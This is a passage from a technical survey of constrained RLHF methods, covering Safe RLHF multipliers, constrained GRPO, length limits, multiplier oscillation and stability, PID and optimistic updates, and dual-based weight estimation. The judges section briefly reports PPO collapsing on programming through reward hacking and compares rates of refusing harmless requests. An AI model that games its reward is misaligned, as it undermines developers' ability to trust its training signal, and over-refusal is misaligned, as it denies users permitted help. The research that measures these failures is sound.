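To bound the weights, the team passed each multiplier through a sigmoid function and mixed the advantages as

A = (N − Σ_j w_j) A_0 + Σ_j w_j A_j,

where w_j is the bounded weight. As the policy breaks more constraints, the main objective loses weight.

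The bound also limits how strongly the algorithm can enforce a constraint. Suppose the policy easily meets one of two constraints (w = 0) but badly violates the other (w = 1). The main objective and the violated constraint then both have a weight of 1, and the constraint's share cannot rise further. If a demanding threshold needs a larger multiplier, the policy will keep missing it.

### Safe RLHF

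*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used a learned multiplier to balance helpfulness and harmlessness, starting from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Labellers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, based on 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made labelling more consistent. Labellers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when the team asked for a single overall preference.

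The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness data. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so the team added a term to the cost model's loss that pushes costs above zero for responses labelled unsafe and below zero for those labelled safe. A cost of 0 then corresponds to a predicted 50% chance that a labeller would label the response unsafe, and a cost of −3 to about 5%.

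The team limited the average cost, not the cost of each response. Let J be the average cost minus the limit. The multiplier update is

ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ,

where α is a step size and a moving average of recent costs provides the estimate of J. Working with ln λ keeps the multiplier positive. It also makes a small multiplier slow to recover, because λ appears in the size of the step.

The policy update uses the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage, all divided by 1 + λ. The division prevents a large multiplier from causing very large updates. The team also splits the KL penalty equally between the reward and the cost, so that each update in effect increases

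(R − λC)/(1 + λ) − (β/2) log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

where R is the reward and C the cost. Multiplying this by 1 + λ shows a side effect. The KL penalty, measured against the helpfulness reward, grows with λ, so a safety violation also pulls the policy closer to its reference.

In each of three rounds, the team collected new preference data, trained new reward and cost models, and continued training the policy, with the previous round's policy as the reference. From the second round, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The settings changed between rounds.

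| Round | Limit on average cost | Initial λ | Step size α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 |

On the team's evaluation prompts, labellers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. When humans compared responses, the final model's Elo score (a rating calculated from wins and losses) was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, a model with these leads would be expected to win about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. When GPT-4 judged, the leads were 245 and 268 points.

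These gains cannot be credited to the multiplier alone, because the data, the prompts and both scoring models also changed between rounds. A better test compares Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still did worse than Safe RLHF in GPT-4's evaluations.

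Even this comparison leaves some doubt. In theory, the correct fixed weight gives the same optimum as a learned one, but that weight may have fallen between the values the team tested, or changing the weight during training may have helped PPO find a better policy. The fixed-weight reward, R − νC, also isn't divided by 1 + λ, so a large ν makes the KL penalty weak relative to the reward.

The constraint also depends on the accuracy of the cost model, which classified about 86% of responses correctly in the third round. Because the limit applies to the average cost, a policy could meet the limit of −3 with costs of −5 for 90% of responses and 10 for the rest, which would probably be harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

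Safe RLHF remains a common starting point. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that handle images as well as text and keeps the division by 1 + λ. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fine-tunes Pythia-70m, a very small language model, using the reward and cost models that Dai's team released.

### Learned weights with GRPO

Recent work often uses GRPO, which has no value network, instead of PPO. GRPO calculates a response's advantage by subtracting the average reward for responses to the same prompt from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of those responses' rewards. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division can interfere with the multipliers.

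Combining the reward and costs using the multipliers and then standardising the total gives signal k an effective weight of λ_k σ_k/σ_total, where σ_k is that signal's standard deviation within the group and σ_total is that of the combined signal. If correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 and format errors 0.1, equal multipliers give correctness five times as much influence. Raising one multiplier also changes σ_total, and therefore the effective weights of the other signals.

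One remedy is to standardise each signal separately and then apply the multipliers, but this no longer optimises exactly the original Lagrangian. For example, if one response in a group of 16 breaks a rule, its standardised cost is almost 4, so rare violations get extra emphasis.

They tested both versions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The main objective was short answers, and the constraints were correctness, formatting and whole-number answers. The table shows the share of correct answers and the average length in tokens. GDPO standardises each signal separately but does not learn the weights.

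| Method | 1.5B parameters | 3B parameters | 7B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9%, 297 | 77.0%, 330 | 76.8%, 127 |
| PPO with multipliers | 60.4%, 347 | 64.2%, 753 | 89.1%, 328 |
| GRPO with multipliers, combined first | 64.0%, 247 | 75.1%, 335 | 73.1%, 120 |
| GRPO with multipliers, standardised first | 71.2%, 293 | 80.2%, 350 | 88.7%, 257 |

When the algorithm combined the signals before standardising them, learned multipliers gave fewer correct answers than GDPO at the two larger sizes. When it standardised each signal separately, the clearest gain was at 1.5 billion parameters, where accuracy rose by 8 percentage points and the answers stayed about the same length. At 7 billion, accuracy rose by 12 points but the answers were twice as long. Putting more weight on correctness in GDPO might have had a similar effect.

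The same paper also shows that setting a threshold does not guarantee that the model will meet it. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan driving routes and required 99% compliance with each of three safety rules. On difficult test scenes based on real driving, the model avoided at-fault collisions 95.7% of the time, stayed in the drivable area 92.8% of the time, and followed the correct direction 98.9% of the time. Hand-chosen weights with the same standardisation gave 93.2%, 76.5% and 97.1%.

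### Limits on response length

Response length is a convenient constraint for testing learned weights, because software can measure it exactly. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models with a limit on the average number of tokens per response. With a limit of 2,000, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average across four mathematics benchmarks fell from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, while its accuracy fell only from 51.1% to 50.3%. Ordinary GRPO training gave 48.4% accuracy with 3,484 tokens. The limit applied to the training problems, so the model could exceed it on harder ones.

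Using the Lagrangian directly failed in this task. It subtracts λ(length − B)/B from the reward, which gives a bonus to any response shorter than B, and the model soon began writing extremely short, useless answers. Liu's team therefore penalises only the tokens above B, but still updates the multiplier λ using the plain average length.

They also cap the multiplier at B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the longest permitted response. Without this cap, a long correct answer could score lower than a short wrong one. Their theoretical guarantee is weak at these settings. It bounds the accuracy lost to the one-sided penalty by B/L_max, which is about 50 percentage points when B is 2,000 and L_max is 4,000.

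*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares fixed and learned multipliers more directly. It uses a similar one-sided penalty and keeps the rest of the training the same. Each fixed multiplier equals the starting value of the corresponding learned one. The table shows average accuracy and length on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model and target length | Fixed multiplier | Learned multiplier |
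|---|---|---|
| 1.5B parameters, 4,000 tokens | 31.5%, 6,635 tokens | 33.9%, 5,873 tokens |
| 4B parameters, 12,000 tokens | 73.5%, 15,953 tokens | 74.6%, 14,428 tokens |
| 4B parameters, 8,000 tokens | 69.9%, 12,072 tokens | 70.1%, 12,042 tokens |

Learning the multiplier made responses shorter and more accurate in the first two rows and made almost no difference in the third. The comparison used only one fixed value for each setting, so a well-chosen fixed multiplier might have matched the learned one in every row.

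### What the user still has to choose

The main advantage of learned weights is that a developer can state a requirement in its own units, such as 2,000 tokens or 99% compliance, instead of guessing which weight will produce it. The weight can also change as the policy improves. Learned weights are most useful when the right weight is unknown or varies during training.

The developer still has to choose the thresholds, and the loss of quality at 10% above or below the proxy points shows that this choice can matter a lot. The multipliers also need starting values, step sizes and sometimes ceilings, which take varying amounts of tuning. Liu's team changed the token limit from 2,000 to 1,000 without adjusting anything else, and the average length during training stayed near the limit. But the LEASH experiments used a multiplier step size ten times as large for the 8,000-token target as for the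 12,000-token target, and Dai's team changed both the starting value and the step size between rounds.

With several reference models, the thresholds would be KL budgets, which are harder to choose than token limits. None of these experiments gave each of several references its own budget, so they did not test how well learned multipliers would handle strong disagreement between references.

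## Why the learned weights oscillate, and the remedies

A multiplier keeps rising for as long as the policy violates its constraint, so it peaks just as the policy first meets the threshold. It then pushes the policy well past the threshold, falls while the constraint is satisfied, and is too low when the violation returns. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recorded this cycle while training simulated robots to avoid hazards. The multiplier lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the constrained quantity. Control engineers associate this lag with integral control, which responds only to accumulated error, and the ordinary multiplier update is a form of integral control.

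### The average and the last iterate

The Lagrangian of constrained RLHF is concave in the policy and linear in the multipliers when the policy can be any distribution. For such problems, standard theory guarantees that the average policy over a training run approaches the solution. Li and colleagues point out that developers deploy the last iterate, which the guarantee does not cover. To deploy the average, a developer would have to keep every version of the policy and pick one at random for each response, because averaging the networks' parameters gives a different model.

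Their example of failure is a game in which one player chooses x to maximise σxy and the other chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players update at the same time with step size γ, the rule is

x ← x + γσy, y ← y − γσx.

Each update multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + γ²σ²), which exceeds 1 for any step size γ, so the players spiral outward. With σ = 1, γ = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0), they are 1.64 from the solution after 100 steps. The average of their positions is only 0.26 away, because points on opposite sides of the spiral cancel. With a fixed step size, the average also diverges eventually, so longer runs need smaller steps.

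Unlike this game, constrained RLHF has a KL penalty, which gives the policy a single best response to any set of multipliers and pulls it towards that response. Li's team acknowledge this but note that the problem is still linear in the multipliers, so the usual guarantee that the last iterate converges does not apply. Whether the last policy converges then depends on the step sizes.

### A stability condition

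Take one policy parameter and one constraint, and let u and v be the distances of the parameter and the multiplier from their values at the solution. For small distances, simultaneous updates are approximately

u ← u + γ(−μu + av), v ← v − ηau.

Here γ and η are the step sizes for the policy and the multiplier. The slope a measures how quickly the constrained reward changes with the parameter, and the curvature μ measures how strongly the objective pulls the parameter back. When the system oscillates, each update multiplies the squared size of the oscillation by

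1 − γμ + γηa².

With moderate steps, the oscillation therefore dies out only if ηa² < μ. The policy's step size cancels out of this condition, so training the policy more slowly does not help.

Expected rewards are linear in the policy's probabilities, so when optimizing over distributions, all the curvature comes from the KL term and μ is proportional to β. Halving β halves the largest stable step for the multiplier. A developer who weakens the KL penalty to get more reward may therefore have to use a smaller step for the multiplier.

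Alternating updates, which compute the multiplier's step from the policy's new position instead of its old one, are much more stable. Each step multiplies the squared size of the oscillation by 1 − γμ, regardless of η, as long as γηa² < 4 − 2γμ. In the game without a KL penalty, μ is zero, so the players circle the solution without approaching it. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier proof that alternating updates stay bounded in such games while simultaneous ones diverge. It also notes that alternating requires no extra computation here, because the algorithm measures the constraint once either way.

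The general constrained RLHF algorithm from Li's team also alternates updates, as does the constrained PPO step described earlier. So the spiral in their game is more a warning about simultaneous updates than a description of common practice.

However, the Lagrangian need not be concave in a network's parameters. The curvature μ can then be negative, and if it is, even alternating updates spiral outward.

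### The two-action example

Li and colleagues also give a small RLHF problem with one prompt and two responses, A and B. Response A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, but the policy may give A at most 30% of the time. The reference policy gives A exactly 30% of the time, and β is 0.05. The best policy is the reference itself, and the correct multiplier is 1.

If p is the probability of A, the curvature at the solution is βp(1 − p) = 0.0105 and the slope has size p(1 − p) = 0.21. Simultaneous updates are stable only if

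η < 0.0105/0.21² = 0.05/0.21 ≈ 0.24.

Li's team set both step sizes to 0.6, and their ordinary primal-dual run diverged, as the condition predicts for simultaneous updates. Near the solution, the distance to it should grow by about 2.3% per step. With η = 0.1, the distance would shrink by 0.9% per step. Alternating updates with the original step sizes would also converge, shrinking the distance by 1.5% per step. These rates account for the example's natural gradient, which scales each policy step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. The natural gradient doesn't change the 0.24 limit.

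### Delay, momentum and noise

Alternating updates lose their advantage if the measurements are old. When the multiplier responds to the policy from one batch earlier, the updates are simultaneous again. For small steps, a delay of d batches changes the condition to roughly dηa² < μ. Asynchronous training can cause such a delay. A moving average of recent costs, like the one in Safe RLHF, reduces noise but also adds delay.

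Momentum on the multiplier has a similar effect. With a momentum coefficient m, the condition becomes roughly ηa²m/(1 − m)² < μ. The table applies these conditions to the two-action example.

| How the updates work | Largest stable η |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.24 |
| Alternating, one policy step per multiplier update | 31 |
| Alternating, policy fully trained before each multiplier update | 0.48 |
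| Alternating, measurements five batches old | about 0.05 |
| Alternating, momentum of 0.9 on the multiplier | about 0.003 |

The limit of 31 applies only very close to the solution and with exact measurements. Fully training the policy before each multiplier update lowers the limit because the policy then responds as strongly as it can to each change. With momentum of 0.1, the value Moskovitz's team chose, the limit would be about 1.9, so their choice reduces stability only slightly.

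Noise can keep the policy fluctuating around the threshold even when the updates are stable. Each batch gives only an estimate of the average constrained reward, and the error in that estimate reaches the policy through the multiplier. With alternating updates and small steps, the variance of the policy's true constrained reward settles at about ηa²/(2μ) times the variance of that error. In the two-action example with η = 0.6, this factor is about 1.3. A weaker KL penalty makes it larger.

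Having several constraints can worsen the oscillation. If N constraints have the same slope, they all push the policy in the same direction, and the condition for simultaneous updates becomes Nηa² < μ. *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) describes this overlap as a source of oscillation in constrained reinforcement learning. It also describes the opposite problem, in which the corrections for two violated constraints point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

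The condition is especially demanding for KL budgets, because the multiplier on the budget also supplies the curvature. For one prompt and one reference, with no other KL penalty, simultaneous updates are stable when

η < λ³/Var(r),

where λ is the multiplier at the solution and Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the trained policy. With a variance of 1, the largest stable step is 0.001 if λ is 0.1, and 0.000125 if λ is 0.05. A generous budget needs only a small multiplier, so it can be harder to train with than a tight one.

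### Optimistic updates

Optimistic primal-dual training tries to anticipate the next gradient. Let g_t be the amount by which the constrained reward exceeds its threshold in batch t. The ordinary update subtracts ηg_t from the multiplier, while the optimistic update replaces g_t with

2g_t − g_(t−1).

The optimistic update assumes that the latest change will repeat. If the policy was 0.4 below its threshold in the previous batch and is 0.2 below it now, the ordinary update raises the multiplier by 0.2η. The optimistic update leaves the multiplier unchanged, because another improvement of the same size would meet the threshold.

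The full method of Li and colleagues makes predictions for both sides. Each round has four steps.

1. Starting from the saved policy, predict the next policy using the previous predicted multiplier.
2. Starting from the saved multiplier, predict the next multiplier using the previous predicted policy.
3. Go back to the saved policy and update it using the new predicted multiplier.
4. Go back to the saved multiplier and update it using the new predicted policy.

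In the two-action example, this method converged with the step sizes that made the ordinary updates diverge. The linear approximation predicts that the distance shrinks by about 5.8% per step, nearly four times as fast as with alternating updates.

Li's team prove that, over all distributions and with suitable step sizes, the last iterate approaches the solution at a geometric rate:

KL(π*‖π_t) + ‖λ* − λ_t‖² ≤ Cρ^(t−1), with ρ < 1,

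where π* and λ* are the optimal policy and multipliers and C is a constant. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards and a reference policy that gives every response a probability of at least some p_min > 0. For language models, p_min is extremely small: below 10^(−112) even for Ziegler's 24-token continuations.

The guarantee is weaker for parameterized policies. If the log-probabilities change smoothly with the parameters and the error in each policy update is small, the last iterate converges only to a neighbourhood of the solution. The bound on the neighbourhood's size approaches 2/(1 − ρ) times an error term, which is a factor of 200 if ρ is 0.99. The parameter updates match the exact updates over distributions when every response has its own parameter, but a neural network shares its parameters across responses.

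An experiment tested the idea on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF and about 27,000 training prompts. The policy update was ordinary PPO and only the multiplier used the optimistic rule, so the experiment did not test the full algorithm in the theorem. The optimistic run met the safety constraint and kept a competitive reward. The run without the optimistic rule ended with worse safety and scored lower on helpfulness and safety in a later evaluation by reward and cost models.

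The researchers deliberately chose step sizes that would make the ordinary method unstable: 5 × 10^(−5) for the policy and 0.5 for the multiplier. Dai's team used multiplier step sizes of 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, although the two update formulas may differ. The experiment shows that optimism can stabilize a badly tuned run, but it does not compare optimism with the ordinary method tuned to a smaller step, which might have done just as well.

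### Proportional and derivative control

Stooke's team had earlier borrowed a remedy from control engineering. A PID controller combines three responses to an error: proportional to its current size, to its accumulated total (integral), and to its rate of change (derivative). Applied to a multiplier, the rule is

λ = max(0, K_P × violation + K_I × accumulated violation + K_D × latest increase in cost).

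The ordinary multiplier update uses only the integral term of a PID controller. The proportional term lets the multiplier fall as soon as the violation starts to shrink, and the derivative term raises it when the cost is rising, even before the policy breaks the limit.

Sohrabi and colleagues show that the optimistic rule is a special case. Since 2g_t − g_(t−1) equals g_t + (g_t − g_(t−1)), it is proportional-integral (PI) control with equal gains. This explains why optimism works. For small steps, a proportional gain κ changes the condition for simultaneous updates to roughly

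ηa² < μ + κa².

When κ is at least η, any positive curvature is enough, however weak the KL penalty.

A larger proportional gain can also compensate for negative curvature. In the earlier problem of minimising cos x with a limit on sin x, a limit of 0.5 puts the solution at 30 degrees, where μ is −1.15 and a² is 0.75. Ordinary multiplier updates spiral away from this solution, but PI control with small steps approaches it if κ exceeds about 1.5.

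In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, proportional control removed most of the oscillation in cost across a wide range of integral gains. It also allowed higher rewards for a given amount of constraint violation on a task in which a four-legged robot had to reach goals. Derivative control prevented the cost from overshooting its limit.

Making the ordinary multiplier faster also reduced the oscillation in these experiments. This does not contradict the stability condition, which describes small movements around the solution. With a slow multiplier, the policy can violate the constraint for a long time before it gets near the solution. The fastest multipliers jumped between extremes, which lowered the robot's reward.

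Sohrabi's team tested PI control on other kinds of neural network. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier while allowing at most 30% of the weights in each layer to be active. The table shows the results, all with the same multiplier step size.

| Multiplier update | Test accuracy | Active weights compared with the 30% limit, across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.1% | 5.2 to 27.8 points below |
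| Momentum of 0.3 | 82.5% | 2.3 to 26.3 points below |
| Reset to zero once the constraint is met | 85.3% | from the limit to 1.2 points above |
| PI control | 86.2% | 1.7 points below to 0.1 above |

The ordinary multiplier removed far more weights than necessary, which lowered accuracy. But PI control can amplify noise, because the proportional term reacts immediately to every measurement error. In a fairness experiment with ten constraints, the multipliers were unstable until a moving average was used to smooth the proportional term. With smoothing, PI control reached 92.4% training accuracy, compared with 89% for the ordinary update, and the final violation was the same.

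PID control also adds settings to tune, as *CSPO* (2026) notes, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of benchmark tasks, warns that gains set too high can themselves cause oscillation. Lim and Yoo tried 30 combinations of gains, with five random seeds each, on a simulated robot with limits on its position and speed. Only a narrow range, around an integral gain of 0.001, kept the robot near its limits fairly steadily. The good results with one constraint may therefore not carry over to several that interact. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) still describes the empirical evidence on automatic multiplier updates as limited.

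### Barriers instead of learned multipliers

A multiplier oscillates because it remembers past violations. Dhillon and colleagues avoid this by calculating each constraint's weight from its current slack, the amount by which the average reward exceeds the threshold. They add a logarithmic barrier to the loss, a penalty that grows steeply as the slack approaches zero. With N constraints, this is equivalent to giving constraint i the weight

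λ_i = ε/(N max(s_i, ε²)),

where s_i is the slack and ε sets the sharpness of the barrier. With two constraints and ε = 0.1, a slack of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.1 and a slack of 0.05 gives a weight of 1. A violated constraint gets a weight of 5. During training, ε shrinks towards zero, so easily satisfied constraints lose their influence and violated ones gain weight.

Starting with a very small ε makes training unstable, because small changes in slack then cause large changes in weight. The team also estimate the slack with a moving average, which brings back some memory and delay. They acknowledge that no convergence guarantee covers their setting.

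They compared the method with learned multipliers by training LLaMA-7B to follow instructions, subject to minimum average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The objective was a supervised loss on example responses, with no KL penalty. Both methods met the constraints, but learned multipliers exceeded the minimum scores by more than necessary and led to slightly higher losses.

| Minimum helpfulness, harmlessness | Loss with learned multipliers | Loss with barriers |
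|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 | 0.822 | 0.818 |
| 3, 3 | 0.822 | 0.814 |
| 2, 4 | 0.825 | 0.820 |

The differences are consistent but much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.3 reported for every figure. The team's remark that learned multipliers were "extremely sensitive" to their learning rate is more useful to a practitioner. The barrier method has no multiplier learning rate to tune.

### A mixture of judges

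*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a method from Meta that uses no multipliers. Judges check each response against the constraints that apply to its task, and the response has to pass every check. Some judges are simple programs that compare an answer with the correct one or run code against tests, and others are language models that look for false claims or unsafe content.

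The researchers propose three ways to train on the results.

| Optimiser | Training signal |
|---|---|
| CRPG | A policy gradient in which responses that fail a check earn zero |
| CRRAFT | Imitation of the best response that passes, weighted by its reward |
| CODPO | A DPO loss that prefers the best passing response to the worst failing one |

In CRPG, a passing response earns

σ(r(y) − r(y_0)) × max(0, 1 − log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]/KL_max),

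where y_0 is a baseline response to the same prompt and KL_max is a limit in nats. The first factor estimates the probability that people would prefer the response to the baseline, which makes rewards comparable between prompts. The second reduces the reward as the policy's probability for the response rises above the reference's. If the first factor is 0.8, the log-ratio is 5 nats and the limit is 20, the response earns 0.6. CRPG then subtracts the batch average. With an average of 0.4, this response gets a weight of 0.2 and a failing response gets −0.4, so training makes the failing response less likely.

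Xu's team divided prompts into five tasks, including general chat, mathematics and coding, and harmful requests. They chose the reward model, judges and KL limit separately for each task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for 600 steps with batches of 1,024. For comparison, they also trained with PPO, using a single reward model and no judges, and with DPO.

| Measure | DPO | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
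|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate in general chat | 16.3% | 24.8% | 25.9% | 43.2% | 18.1% |
| MATH, competition problems | 45% | 46% | 48% | 47% | 46% |
| HumanEval, programming without examples | 59% | 0.6% | 76% | 70% | 57% |
| HumanEval with four examples | 70% | 66% | 71% | 68% | 67% |
| Safety violations | 2% | 3% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 17% | 12% | 4% | 12% | 24% |

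PPO collapsed on programming when the prompt contained no examples, though it could still program when given them. The researchers attribute the collapse to reward hacking. CRPG without judges also declined on this test after about 180 steps, which is good evidence that the judges kept CRPG from collapsing. However, CRPG had more safety violations than PPO, and CODPO refused harmless requests more often than any other method.

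The team did not compare their optimisers with a primal-dual method, so none of this shows whether removing the multipliers helped. The judges require every response to pass, so they cannot replace a multiplier that enforces an average. The combined update still uses fixed weights for the five tasks, which a developer also has to choose.

The same approach could give each of several reference models its own KL limit for individual responses, but Xu's team used only one reference. If the references disagreed strongly, few responses might satisfy every limit. CRRAFT skips a prompt when neither the baseline response nor any sampled response satisfies every constraint, so it could learn mainly from prompts on which the references already agree.

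## Computing the weights before training the model

The multipliers oscillate because the algorithm adjusts them while the policy is still changing. A developer can avoid this by first computing the correct multipliers from responses already sampled from the reference policy, then training the policy once with them fixed. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, developed this approach for constrained RLHF with a single reference. It extends to KL budgets for several references, but the multipliers are then much harder to estimate.

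### The dual function

Huang's team requires a minimum improvement over the reference on each safety score g_j:

max_π E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref), subject to E_π[g_j] − E_ref[g_j] ≥ b_j.

Let h_j(x, y) = g_j(x, y) − E_ref[g_j] − b_j, so that each constraint becomes E[h_j] ≥ 0. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = E[r + Σ_j λ_j h_j] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

For fixed multipliers, maximising L is ordinary RLHF with the reward r + Σ_j λ_j h_j. The RLHF objective for each prompt equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π_opt), as the first section showed, so its maximum is β log Z. Writing Z as an average over the reference's responses gives the highest value that L can reach for those multipliers:

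D(λ) = β E_x[log E_{y∼π_ref} exp((r + Σ_j λ_j h_j)/β)].

This is the dual function. It depends on the reference model's responses and their scores but not on the policy, so a developer can estimate it without training a model. If Slater's condition holds, the non-negative multipliers that minimise D are the correct ones for the constrained problem, and the minimum equals that problem's best value.

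The dual function D is also convex. For any one policy, L is linear in the multipliers. With one multiplier, each policy gives a straight line, and D is the highest of these lines at each point. The maximum of a set of straight lines never bends downwards, and the same argument works with several multipliers. A simple downhill search therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

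The derivative of D with respect to λ_j is the average of h_j under the best policy for those multipliers. With one constraint, the second derivative is the safety score's variance under that policy, averaged over prompts and divided by β.

In the two-response example from the previous section, the policy may give response A at most 30% of the time. D is 0.94 at λ = 0, 0.30 at λ = 1 and 0.58 at λ = 2. Its minimum is at λ = 1, which is the correct multiplier. The ordinary primal-dual run spiralled away from this value.

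### Estimating first, then training once

In practice, the method has four steps.

1. The reference policy writes many responses to each prompt, and the reward and safety models score them.
2. For a trial value of λ, each stored response gets a weight proportional to exp((r + Σ_j λ_j g_j)/β). The weighted average of the safety scores estimates how safe the best policy for that λ would be.
3. The algorithm raises the multiplier of any constraint that this policy would miss and lowers the others, stopping at zero. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the multipliers settle.
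4. The developer trains one policy with the fixed reward r + Σ_j λ_j g_j.

Only the last step trains a language model, and the developer can reuse the stored scores for other thresholds or another value of β. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead uses an iterative method that trains a policy for the current multiplier each time it needs a new slope of the dual function.

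For step 4, Huang and colleagues use DPO instead of PPO. They take pairs of responses, calculate each response's combined reward, and choose a winner at random with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. They then train on these artificial preferences as if people had supplied them.

Another version of the method is for developers who have preference data but no score models. It first trains a separate DPO model for each quality, then uses β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] from each model as the score for that quality. With one safety constraint, this takes three DPO runs, so "one-shot" describes only the final stage. This version did slightly worse, which the team attributes mainly to inaccurate log-probabilities from the first models.

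The same idea applies to max-min training, which maximises the reward of the worst-off group. The multipliers are then weights on the groups that sum to one. The minimum of the dual function can spread the weight over several groups, although Huang and colleagues suggest that it always puts all the weight on one. Suppose group 1 gets a reward of 1 from response A, group 2 gets 1 from response B, and all other rewards are zero. If the reference model gives each response half the time and β = 0.1, the dual function is 0.93 with all the weight on either group and 0.50 with equal weights. The correct policy gives A and B equally often, whereas a policy trained for group 1 alone would almost never give B.

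### How well the predictions held

Huang's team tested the method on the reproduction of Alpaca-7B, with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They stored 128 responses for each of 1,000 prompts, set β to 0.1 and imposed one safety constraint at eight levels. The table compares the predicted change in the average safety score with a 95% confidence interval for the trained model.

| Multiplier | Predicted change | Trained model |
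|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions lie within the interval. In the other two cases, the trained model was safer than predicted. This is good accuracy for a calculation that involves no training.

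However, it does not show that the models reached the true optimum. With β = 0.1, one extra unit of combined score multiplies a response's weight by about 22,000, so the estimate often amounts to picking the best of 128 responses. The true optimum could favour even better responses that are too rare to appear in the sample. The same cost model also supplied the training signal and the measurement.

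When GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses, models trained with this method were the safest at any given level of helpfulness among the methods compared, which included Safe RLHF.

Training each model took about 15 hours on one NVIDIA A6000 GPU. In an appendix, Huang's team compares this with 20 hours on a more powerful GPU for a run by Moskovitz's team and an estimated 40 to 60 hours for Safe RLHF, and concludes that the method cuts running time by at least 25%. The comparison is loose because Moskovitz's team trained GPT-2, a much smaller model, and Huang's team extrapolated the Safe RLHF figure from that run, since Dai's team had not reported one.

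### The dual function for KL budgets

The derivation for several references is just as short. With a budget of τ_k nats for each reference π_k and fixed multipliers λ_k that add up to Λ, the Lagrangian is the multi-reference objective with β = Λ and weights λ_k/Λ, plus the constant Σ_k λ_k τ_k. The references combine into their geometric mean, so the maximum is again the logarithm of a sum:

D(λ) = Λ E_x[log Σ_y Π_k π_k(y|x)^(λ_k/Λ) exp(r(x, y)/Λ)] + Σ_k λ_k τ_k.

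This function is convex for the same reason as before. Its slope with respect to λ_k is τ_k − KL(π_λ‖π_k), where π_λ is the best policy for the current multipliers. Minimising the function therefore raises the multiplier of any budget that this policy exceeds. The developer chooses only the budgets, and the minimisation determines both β and the reference weights.

Take the earlier references (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), and suppose response A earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. Both budgets are 0.4 nats. Giving A more often brings the policy closer to π_1 at first but takes it further from π_2, so a reasonable guess is that only the second budget matters. With λ_1 = 0, the best policy is proportional to

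(0.1 e^(1/λ_2), 0.2, 0.7).

The policy's divergence from π_2 is exactly 0.4 nats when λ_2 is about 0.50, and the policy is then (0.447, 0.123, 0.430). Its divergence from π_1 is 0.367 nats, which is below the first budget, so the guess is correct. The dual function at these multipliers is 0.447, the same as the policy's expected reward, which proves that no policy within the budgets has a higher expected reward.

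The first reference has zero weight, so the second stage is ordinary RLHF with π_2 as the only reference and β ≈ 0.50. Fixed positive weights would keep both references. With equal weights, for example, the best policy within both budgets gives A only 41.4% of the time and gives B twice as often as the true optimum does. Over many prompts, a reference has zero weight only if the policy's average divergence from it stays within the budget without any penalty.

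The dual function can also show, before training starts, that no policy can meet the budgets. If the budgets for both references in the example are 0.3 nats, the dual function is about −1.2 at λ_1 = λ_2 = 50. This value is an upper bound on the expected reward of any policy that meets the budgets, but no reward in the example is below zero, so no such policy exists.

*Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training* used a dual method to train diffusion models under KL constraints. The language-model methods in this section constrain scores or preferences instead, so they do not directly test KL budgets for several references.

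### Where the estimates fail

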